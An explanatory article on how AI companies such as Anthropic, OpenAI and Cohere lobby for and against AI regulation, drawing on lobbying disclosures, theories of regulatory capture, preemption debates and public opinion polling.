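# How technology companies support and oppose AI regulation

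## What corporate social voice is and how it reaches AI law

Technology companies that build artificial intelligence also take part in deciding how governments regulate it. Their executives give speeches and testify to legislatures, their lobbyists meet officials, their lawyers suggest wording for bills, and some of them pay for election campaigns. Most of this happens in the US Congress and state capitols, and a good deal in the European Union. Some companies have asked for binding rules on their own products, some have fought such rules, and several have done both, depending on the bill.

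### Public voice and political activity

Corporate social voice is a company's public stand on a policy or social question, made in its own name or its chief executive's. Corporate political activity is much broader. The business scholar Thomas Lyon, in *The Meaning of Corporate Political Responsibility*, uses the term for any attempt by a company to influence the political process. He objects to the common use of "lobbying" for all of it, since lobbying is specifically giving information to officials, through the company's own staff or a hired firm. He also includes campaign money, support for think tanks, advertising to shift public opinion, "grassroots" groups that a business secretly pays for, and messages urging employees to be politically active. Rice Business adds testimony at public hearings and work through industry trade groups.

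Corporate voice and political activity overlap. A chief executive who endorses a bill on television is both using the company's voice and trying to influence the political process. But unlike voice, which is public by definition, a lot of political activity takes place out of public view. US companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying, but some people do a lobbyist's work under the title of adviser and so escape the disclosure rules. Lyon cites an estimate that this "shadow lobbying" may be as large as disclosed lobbying.

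In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy document with positions definite enough that anyone can hold the company to them. Anthropic argues that developers of the most powerful models should hire outside evaluators, that governments should have some way to stop dangerous models, and that Congress should leave state AI laws alone unless it passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal.

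On 20 July Anthropic filed its lobbying report for April to June, as the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires every quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists seven lobbyists, more than a dozen bills, and the bodies they contacted: both houses of Congress, the White House Office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The report does not include Anthropic's position on any bill or issue. The entry for the AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, reads "matters related to export controls and distillation" (distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs), which a company could file whether it supported or opposed the bill. Much of the rest concerns subjects outside the framework's rules for developers, including military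 procurement, children's online safety, energy and jobs. The report does not name preemption, on which Anthropic had taken a definite position in June, though an entry on AI "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" is broad enough to cover it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed even less for the last quarter of 2025. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in spending and a few general topics, such as cybersecurity and copyright, but no bills.

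None of this shows that either company argued one way in public and another in private, because the disclosure form has no field for positions. Outsiders can't tell from a public statement how hard the company pushed for that position. The filing gives them some idea of the company's effort, but not which side it took.

### How companies came to speak on social questions

Companies have long argued with governments about taxes, tariffs and subsidies, mostly out of public view. In Chief Executive's *The Main Drivers of CEO Activism*, business scholar Michael Toffel described the traditional method as campaign funding and lobbying through industry associations, over policies that would help or hurt the firm. In the 2010s it became common for chief executives to speak in their own names about matters with no obvious connection to profit. *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (Toffel and Chatterji,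 2019) defines CEO activism as leaders speaking out on social and environmental policy "not directly related to their company's core business".

In 2015, Apple's Tim Cook publicly opposed a "religious liberty" bill in Indiana. A year later, the governor of Georgia announced a veto of a similar bill, which would have let faith-based businesses and nonprofits discriminate against same-sex couples. The chief executives of Intel, Salesforce and Unilever had publicly pressed for that veto, according to an opinion article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"CEO activism" on social issues is having a political impact* (2016). The timing suggests that the executives influenced the governor but doesn't prove it, because other people were pressing the governor too.

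By 2020 management writers were treating corporate social voice as a skill that companies should have. *The Corporate Social Mind*, a book for corporate leaders by Feldmann and Alberg-Seberich, lists eight traits of a socially minded company. The fifth is "have a social voice", which comes after "listen before acting". The list also appears in a survey report of the same name by Feldmann, Alberg-Seberich and Thayer (2020). Their polling, done in June 2020 during the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's death, found wide support for companies taking a stand.

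In the backlash that followed, Republican-led states passed laws against "woke capitalism", as Gatti (2024) notes in a law review article on companies' political speech. Lyon opens with a 2021 warning from Senator Ted Cruz to outspoken chief executives that Republicans might not take their calls when they next needed a tax break or a regulatory change. If politicians carry out such threats, a company that speaks out publicly can lose access to them in its private political work.

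Toffel and Chatterji's definition would exclude AI regulation, because rules on AI models concern the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. When the head of an AI company calls for regulation, they appeal publicly to the good of society, as Cook did on Indiana, but they have a direct commercial stake, like a steelmaker discussing steel tariffs. Cook had no evident commercial stake in Indiana's bill, which made his sincerity easier to believe. AI executives do not get that benefit of the doubt, although having a stake in a question does not make a person wrong or dishonest about it.

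### The companies and groups involved

Frontier developers are at the centre. They build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a measurable definition, so they usually define these models by the computing power used to train them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Anthropic's framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a test of capability might work better.

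Six frontier developers matter most here. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI. Google makes the Gemini models, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. Microsoft sells AI through its cloud and office software and was an early, major investor in OpenAI. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes the Grok chatbot. The big, older firms lobby Washington on many other issues, so a frontier safety bill is only one of their concerns. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that in early 2026 Microsoft lobbied on tax, digital trade and software patents as well as AI.

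The developers' investors include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with holdings in many AI start-ups. The developers' suppliers include Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips and lobby on export controls. Smaller developers train modest models or build products on other companies' models, and they usually worry that rules written for the largest companies will also apply to them.

Trade associations lobby in their own name with their members' money. For example, the Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier.

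The remaining participants are advocacy groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for AI safeguards, while Issue One and the Project On Government Oversight track the industry's spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC, backs candidates who favour lighter regulation, while Public First backs candidates who favour safety rules. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Companies and advocates are not always separate, since Public First received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

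### Where a company can act on a bill

Bills in Congress and in the state legislatures pass through much the same stages, and a company can push at every one of them.

Companies can start to influence a law before the bill exists. Legislators have small staffs and few of them know how AI models work, so they may welcome a company's memo or a paragraph of ready-made text. Definitions are worth the most effort, because moving a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP can decide which firms the law covers. Drafting help usually leaves no public record. The exception is a published blueprint such as OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which came out on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's framework.

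Once a member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text or never take it up. Most bills die this way. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Few will get a vote, which favours opponents, who only need a bill to stall. Companies testify and send letters at this stage, and in some states they register support, opposition, or support on condition of a change.

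Companies and legislators bargain over amendments. A company may offer to drop its opposition if the sponsor narrows a definition, delays the start date or removes a clause on lawsuits. A late endorsement can therefore mean either that the company changed its position or that legislators changed the bill to suit it, and the only way to find out which is to compare the drafts.

Both chambers must then pass the same text in floor votes, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber, and lobbyists turn to counting undecided members. The decision then rests with one person, the governor or the president, who can sign or veto the bill. A public letter from a well-known chief executive probably counts for more at this stage than at any earlier one, as Georgia's veto suggests. New York's governor can also agree to sign in return for amendments that the legislature passes afterwards.

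Companies can still influence a law after it is signed. Statutes often leave details to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from the public, and then issues the final version. Companies submit many comments and sometimes sue. Anthropic's proposal would have an agency review at least once a year which developers the law covers, reopening a question that lobbyists had fought over in the legislature.

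In the European Union, by contrast, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, with few exceptions. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, each amend the text and then agree on a common version with the Commission's help, usually in closed meetings. No president can veto the result. Companies lobby the Commission before a draft exists and members of Parliament afterward. They also lobby national governments, so a firm whose home government is sympathetic has an ally with a vote in the Council. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, but much of its practical content comes later, in guidelines, technical standards and codes of practice that companies help write. OpenAI has published a single governance framework to explain how its practices line up with both California's frontier law and the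 EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

### Four kinds of duty

AI bills differ in length and ambition, but four kinds of duty keep coming back.

Transparency means that a developer must publish what it knows about its models' dangers and what it does about them. The usual documents are a safety framework, which describes how the company tests for severe risks, and a system card, which reports test results for a new model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require both from large developers. Anthropic would add a report on overall risk every six months and give developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the government. Transparency is the easiest duty to enact. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and concludes that the most demanding ones made little progress,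 while modest ones that match existing industry practice became law.

Anthropic proposes independent evaluation, in which each large developer would regularly engage at least one evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish its own review, including any disagreements. A developer that picks its own evaluator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random. Anthropic also admits that few qualified evaluators exist yet.

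Liability determines who pays when a model causes harm. People can already sue under state law over negligence or defective products, though courts have had little time to work out how those laws apply to AI. A bill can increase a developer's liability or reduce it, for example through a "safe harbor" that shields any company that followed the rules. Anthropic rejects safe harbors in its framework, which says that complying with the federal regime should not give companies immunity from state claims. Civil penalties are separate because they go to the government. A company might well accept fines for failing to publish a document and still fight hard against lawsuits by victims, since it cannot know in advance how large the damages would be.

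The most contested duty is to obey a government that can block a model. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A Markup*, the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot stop a deployment, whereas Anthropic proposes a regime like that of the US aviation regulator, in which the government can block or reverse one. Anthropic's proposal is more flexible than that suggests. The full framework recommends transparency and outside evaluation but presents the blocking power only as a set of "possible approaches". The agency could act only on specified failings, such as a missing report or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and perhaps only by going to court. Anthropic also uses the phrase "block or deter" throughout, which could cover fines as well as blocking.

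In June 2026 the Trump administration, without waiting for a statute, effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this as a de facto licensing scheme. A law on blocking deployment would therefore also limit a power that officials already use informally, and a developer could want one for that reason alone.

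### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt narrowly or broadly, and it can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which address catastrophic risks from frontier models, but Congress has passed none. A company that calls for "one national standard" may therefore want stricter rules for the whole country, or it may want to eliminate the only existing rules. Its position on preemption usually shows which it wants.

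President Trump has urged Congress to override state AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both attach conditions to such preemption. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports preempting state laws on frontier safety risks once "a comprehensive federal framework" is in place, with testing of the most capable models by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic wants any preemption limited to the specific safety functions that the federal law takes over, with states free to act on everything else, including child safety and consumer protection.

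The two are fairly close on scope, but they differ over how strong the federal law must be first. "Comprehensive" is open to interpretation. Anthropic requires a law that matches or exceeds the strongest measures in its own framework, and in June 2026 it said the blocking power it wanted went beyond any proposal then before Congress. No pending bill qualified by that standard, so Anthropic's conditional support for preemption amounted to opposition at the time.

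## Why a company might support or oppose rules on its own products

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge preemption by what would replace the state laws. A company can judge any bill that way. It might prefer no law, but that may not be possible, so it compares the bill with what it expects if the bill fails.

### Comparing a bill with the alternative

Suppose a strict AI law would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer's lobbyists give the law a 60% chance of passing. The expected cost is 60% of $100 million, or $60 million. Then a senator offers a milder law that would cost the developer $30 million and would certainly pass in place of the strict one. The developer should support the milder law, even if everyone at the company would rather have no law.

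If the strict law has a 40% chance of passing, its expected cost is $40 million, and the milder law still costs less. At 30%, the two cost the same. Below 30%, the developer does better to oppose both bills. At 10%, for example, the milder law would cost three times as much as the strict law's expected cost. The break-even probability is the milder law's cost divided by the strict law's. A company can therefore switch from supporting a bill to opposing it because an election made the stricter alternative less likely, even if no one at the company has changed their beliefs about AI.

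Companies can also lobby to change the odds. If $5 million of lobbying would cut the strict law's chance from 60% to 20%, the expected cost of fighting is $25 million (the $5 million plus 20% of $100 million), which is less than the $30 million compromise. But a cautious company might accept the compromise even if the strict law had only a 25% chance of passing, to rule out the $100 million outcome. Two companies with identical costs can take opposite sides because they disagree about what the legislature will do or how much risk to run. Outsiders can't see those estimates, so it is too easy for them to invent a strategic explanation for any position after the fact.

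### Fixed costs and rivals' costs

Much of the cost of obeying an AI law is fixed. Writing a safety framework, hiring compliance staff and paying an outside evaluator cost about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. If these costs came to $20 million a year, they would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 10% for a company with $200 million.

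A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In the example, the smaller company has to raise its prices, drop products or leave the market, and some of its customers go to the larger one. If the larger company keeps 50 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $40 million in new sales to recover the $20 million the rule costs it, which it would get by winning a fifth of the smaller company's customers.

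Compliance costs give a large company an advantage over a smaller one only if the rule applies to both and they sell to the same customers. They give no advantage over a rival of equal size, which spends the same share of its revenue on compliance. The advantage is also small when costs grow with a company's sales, as liability for harm does.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, apply the argument to large general-purpose AI models. They warn that developers may lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power that newcomers would struggle to meet. They also note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recommended the EU's data protection law as a template for AI rules. Some analysts think the law helped the largest technology companies because they could afford to comply.

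A rule can favor large firms over small ones and still be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of the economist Sam Peltzman's examples. US drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can manage far better than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit. Few people would want to end drug testing because it favors large firms.

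### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

The classic account of why industries seek regulation is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler. Stigler argues that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treats burdensome regulation as the exception. The article is the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

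Stigler argues that an industry may ask for rules rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, whereas control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. When he wrote, the US airline regulator had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters rarely stop such policies, because each voter loses too little to justify the effort of learning about them, while the industry has a great deal at stake.

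Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks. By the early 1930s they were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Stigler also tested his theory on when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations. Those results were much weaker, with more than half of the estimates statistically insignificant. Together, the two tests are thin support for a claim about regulation in general, and Peltzman later proposed a less absolute version of the theory.

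Stigler's point about small firms matters a lot for AI. They have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to get better terms from regulation. When the US government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%.

When Bruce Yandle joined a White House economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to welcome help in getting rid of expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because they shut down the competition, and regulators like them because they are easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later described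 the theory as perhaps "novel but crude".

In AI debates, critics usually cast people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. The comparison explains well why such coalitions win, but it doesn't show whether closing bars on Sunday is a good idea, which depends on how drinking affects people. It also fits frontier AI laws poorly in one respect, because a developer that backs such a law has to obey it, while a bootlegger ignores the law anyway. The developer is more like a bar owner who asks for Sunday closing, who would have little reason to do so without either believing in it or expecting competing bars to suffer more.

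Yandle also notes that new technology can leave companies stuck with rules that once protected them. An AI developer that won a protective rule would face that risk every year. For example, if training gets much cheaper, a computing threshold meant to cover a few very large companies could cover a different set of companies.

### Regulating oneself to forestall a law

A company that expects regulation can also try to make it seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a way to keep opponents out of politics. People who want a law have to organise, which takes time and money. If companies voluntarily do enough of what the law would require, campaigning for the remaining requirements isn't worthwhile.

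Suppose a law would be worth $50 million to campaigners and would cost them $20 million to win. They should campaign for it, since they would gain $30 million overall. But if the companies first adopt measures worth $35 million to the campaigners, the law would add only $15 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so they should not campaign. They are then $5 million better off than if they had campaigned and won, though they have weaker protection than the law would have given.

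Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on toxic chemicals, using growth in the membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases in response to a greater threat. The measure is rough because people who join such groups may also pressure companies as customers and neighbours.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* reaches a similar result for agreements between regulators and polluters, with companies generally agreeing to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. This follows from the decision rule, since a developer facing a 60% chance of a law that would cost it $100 million would accept up to $60 million of voluntary measures to avoid it, but only $10 million if the chance were 10%. When many companies are involved, each is tempted to leave the voluntary measures to the others.

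*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the three groups that might demand environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

Executives of the largest AI companies made a joint promise of this kind on 29 September 2026, when they signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Signing on these terms requires little of the companies, and they would benefit if it reduced the pressure on Congress to regulate them. President Trump also signed the document, which may make it look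 more like public regulation than it is.

### Motives other than strategy

Some executives believe their models could cause a catastrophe, so they have the same reason to want a law as anyone else who believes this. They also know the models better than most people do.

Other companies want rules so that rivals can't cut corners. Suppose two developers would each like to spend an extra month testing a model. If only one waits, it loses $50 million in sales to the other, but if both wait, neither loses anything. Without a law, each has a reason to release early. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition may push developers to skimp on safety research. They report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried in 2023 that other developers would not match OpenAI's safety standards and argued that regulation should impose them. They add that OpenAI was rapidly commercialising its products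 at the same time.

Outsiders can't distinguish this motive from a desire to raise rivals' costs, because both lead a company to ask for a rule that makes its competitors spend more. Whether the rule is good depends on whether that spending prevents harm, which people can debate without settling what anyone at OpenAI privately wanted.

Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to support or oppose regulation. A developer can't be sure today what a court would count as reasonable care. If a statute listed the required tests, the developer could cite having done them as evidence of reasonable care, even if the statute granted no immunity. But a developer has a strong reason to oppose a bill that creates new grounds for suing it.

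A company may also sincerely object to how a bill is written. The bill might define "AI model" so loosely that it covers a spreadsheet, or require a test that nobody knows how to run. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios (2023) that early attention from governments was welcome, but that companies selling AI to businesses need different rules from those serving consumers. This position suits Cohere, which sells to businesses, but it is also reasonable, since a bank's internal search tool and a chatbot for teenagers pose different dangers. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and opposes most technology-specific statutes, arguing that they lock in early designs and favour incumbents. Dickinson would leave AI mostly to the general law on fraud, contracts and injury.

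A company may have several motives at once, because people within it can back the same bill for different reasons. A researcher may fear catastrophe, while a finance director may fear a cheaper competitor.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that is free to send and commits the sender to nothing. For example, a company can say "We welcome thoughtful regulation" whether it wants a strict law or no law, so a listener learns nothing from the statement. A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. If a bill would cost a company $100 million and the company's endorsement raises the chance of passage by ten percentage points, the endorsement has an expected cost of $10 million. A company that secretly hoped the bill would fail wouldn't accept that loss without getting something in return.

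This suggests some tests of sincerity.

- **Is the support for specific text?** A company that has endorsed a particular clause can't say later that it had something else in mind.
- **Did it come before the outcome was known?** Once a bill is certain to become law, endorsing it costs nothing extra and may win some goodwill.
- **Is it costly to the company?** The right comparison is again with the law the company expected otherwise. The developer that backed a $30 million law to avoid an expected $60 million was saving money.

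Passing the tests doesn't prove that a company is sincere. Anthropic's $20 million for Public First was a real expense and shows that Anthropic cares who wins elections, but a company trying to shut out competitors would spend the money too.

Voluntary restraint is in some ways better evidence of a company's motives, because the company bears the expense while its rivals remain free not to. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has published an essay that proposes five elements for legislation and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. A company that only wanted to forestall a law would have no reason to ask for one as well. But a company that has already paid for its safety measures may want a law so that its rivals have to pay too. The tests usually cannot rule out this explanation, though they do rule out some others.

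Companies that oppose a bill deserve the same scrutiny as those that support it. A company that says it supports regulation but dislikes a particular bill can propose replacement wording and endorse the bill once legislators adopt that wording. If it raises a new objection after every amendment, it probably objects to more than the drafting.

### Whether large developers want regulation to entrench themselves

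The entrenchment argument combines the fixed costs of compliance with Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation for their own benefit. According to this argument, large developers know that they can afford compliance and start-ups can't, so they ask for regulation, help write it, and end up with a market that no new company can enter. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that this might work because legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate.

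The argument intensified in September 2026, after Amodei proposed that the major AI companies slow down together and give outside evaluators desks in their offices. According to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, Amodei also wanted the US government to mediate the companies' talks, or at least enable them, for antitrust reasons. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused the companies of forming a cartel. Erickson argues that audits are a fixed cost, which big companies absorb easily, while liability grows with what a product does, so a company seeking an advantage would ask for audits. He says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, so its details deserve less weight than its argument. The argument is clever, but Anthropic rejected safe harbors, which is a strange choice for a company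 trying to swap liability for audits.

Gomez made a more careful case in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. The essay also uses the word "cartel", and supports it with two historical examples. In 1975 the US securities regulator designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its rules, and never published criteria for others to qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three such firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In Europe, carmakers won an antitrust exemption in 1985 after arguing that cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

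The ratings example is better because developers would hire their own evaluators under Anthropic's proposal too. Random assignment would limit evaluator shopping, but it would not help a new evaluator get onto the list. That would require the government to publish open criteria.

Gomez has a stake too. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave that warning in June. The view is convenient for him because his company, Cohere, is a Canadian competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic. Cohere gives up nothing by publishing an essay against their proposals, so by the tests above the essay is cheap talk, whatever the quality of its arguments.

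The main reply to the entrenchment argument is that frontier AI laws mostly exempt small companies. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's proposal also exempts smaller developers, through thresholds for revenue and research spending. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would normally pay nothing, so the 10% burden in the earlier example would not apply. Legislators may write laws this way because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, as Stigler observed of oil refiners.

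Thresholds don't remove the problem entirely. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 4% of it on a $20 million programme, forty times the share that a $20 billion company would spend. But a newcomer at the frontier already needs enormous sums for chips and staff. Vipra and Korinek find that these costs alone push the market for the most capable models towards a natural monopoly, where one or a few firms can serve it most cheaply. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, another $20 million is equal to 2% of that budget, which seems unlikely to be the main barrier to competitors.

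Large developers have also opposed bills that exempted small developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, although it applied only to very expensive models. If they had mainly wanted a regulatory barrier, they would probably have supported the bill. The decision rule explains their opposition better, because they thought they could stop the bill, and the governor did veto it.

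Large companies also want different things from one another. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model is easy to follow for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but nearly impossible for one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, circulated a letter supporting such "open-weight" models. The biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it, according to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026). One would expect Anthropic not to sign if it wanted to hold back cheap competitors, but also if it worried about dangerous models that nobody can recall. The signatures are weak evidence too, since a letter is easy to sign.

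The entrenchment argument is therefore a poor general account of what large developers want. It is much stronger against particular provisions that a revenue threshold doesn't soften, such as a closed list of approved evaluators or an antitrust waiver that the leading companies help to design. Vipra and Korinek pointed out in 2023 that developers might agree to go easy on each other's models in evaluations, but might also agree not to race each other into releasing unsafe ones. They suggested that competition regulators publish guidance on which safety agreements they will permit, and make sure that those agreements don't turn into cartels.

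## What the public, employees and investors expect companies to say

A company that takes a side on a bill can lose customers and face protests from its engineers and objections from its shareholders. Pollsters and business scholars have studied what these groups want from companies in general, but have much less evidence about AI companies.

### Whether people want companies to speak out

Bentley University, a business school in Massachusetts, and the polling company Gallup have asked US adults every year since 2022 whether businesses should take a public stance on current events. Marken and Nicola's *Fewer Americans Back Businesses Wading Into Current Events* reports that 41% of 5,458 adults said yes in May 2023, down from 48% a year earlier. The share fell to 38% in 2024, when Gallup surveyed 5,835 adults between 29 April and 6 May. It rose to 51% in the *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society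 Survey* (2025), which covered 3,007 adults between 5 and 12 May. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* reports a share of 47%.

A 13-point rise in one year is much too large to be sampling error, but the four-point fall afterwards is less certain. Democrats account for much of the change. Three-quarters of them wanted businesses to take a stance in 2022, and that share had fallen 22 points by 2024, according to Bentley University and Gallup's *New Bentley-Gallup Survey Reveals Americans Still Want Business to Stay Quiet* (2024). A year later it was back to 71%, compared with 33% of Republicans, as Axios reported in *Americans now support corporate activism again* (2025). Perhaps Democrats wanted companies to stand up to the new Republican president, but support rose among Republicans too, so that can't be the whole explanation.

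Support for businesses taking a public stance also varies by subject. In 2025, 58% wanted them to do so on free speech and 58% on climate change, but only 33% on international conflicts.

Bentley and Gallup also asked employed people about their own employer. In 2025, 60% said it should not communicate a stance on current events to its employees, and most gave a similar answer in 2026. The 2025 question was about messages to staff, so it doesn't show that people want other companies to speak publicly but their own to stay quiet. Employees who dislike receiving political emails at work might still be glad if their employer signed a public letter.

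The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 2,202 adults online from 26 to 28 March 2026 for the Public Affairs Council's *Corporate Engagement in a New Policy Era* (2026). 43% considered it appropriate civic engagement for a company to speak out against a federal policy, 30% considered it corporate overreach, and the rest were unsure. Republicans split almost evenly, 41% to 39%. Only 39% of all adults had seen or heard anything about how businesses were responding to recent policy changes.

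The council represents public affairs professionals, who help companies do this kind of work, and it interprets the results generously. *Americans Expect Companies to Engage* (Horsley, 2026), written for the council, calls engagement "broadly expected". But 43% is not a majority, and people can find something appropriate without expecting it. The survey finding closest to an expectation is that 40% said businesses have a responsibility to speak out against major policy shifts they oppose on ethical grounds. The survey also asked about five policy areas, from tariffs to immigration, but AI was not one of them.

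Researchers at Stanford University asked about chief executives instead of companies. In their 2018 survey of 3,544 people, 65% thought that the heads of large corporations should advocate on social and political issues. *Americans are growing tired of CEOs lecturing them on social issues* (Wahba, 2026) reports that this fell to 55% when the researchers surveyed 2,800 people in 2026. David Larcker, one of the researchers, thinks the public has grown tired of politics in every part of life. Two surveys eight years apart can't show whether support fell steadily or went up and down in between, as it did in the Bentley-Gallup series.

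In 2026, between 43% and 55% of Americans approved of companies or their leaders speaking out, depending on how the question was worded. The Stanford respondents preferred executives to stick to issues connected with their business, which for the head of an AI company clearly include AI regulation. Support was highest among Generation Z (people born from the late 1990s on), 70% of whom wanted chief executives to take positions. AI was among the subjects that interested this group most.

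### What people think about AI and its rules

Only a minority of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with "some" or "a lot" of trust rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27%, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20% in the last year, and 41% of them now have no trust at all. The share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%.

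Most people also want the government to act. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters conducted between 15 and 18 May 2026, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). When asked what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation. Republicans were only six percentage points less likely than Democrats to choose the public interest.

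*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on an earlier Gallup survey done with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank on technology and national security. In that survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans.

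These questions measure a general attitude, so a company can't infer from them how people feel about any particular bill. Almost everyone who opposes an AI bill also says they want to protect the public. The Gallup-SCSP survey didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep, or whether the rules should come from Congress or the states.

### Wanting to hear from companies and trusting them with the rules

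A voter could reasonably want Meta to explain what it thinks of a bill but have no part in drafting it. When a company states its position in public, people can check its reasoning, compare it with what the company does, or ignore it. But a company that writes the rules has power over people who may never know it did so.

In the 2025 Bentley-Gallup data, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust businesses to act in society's best interest (57% versus 39%) but less likely to want them to take public stances (33% versus 71%). Similarly, young adults in 2026 were the most eager to hear from chief executives about AI and the least likely to trust businesses with it. People may want a company to speak because they distrust it and would like its position on the record.

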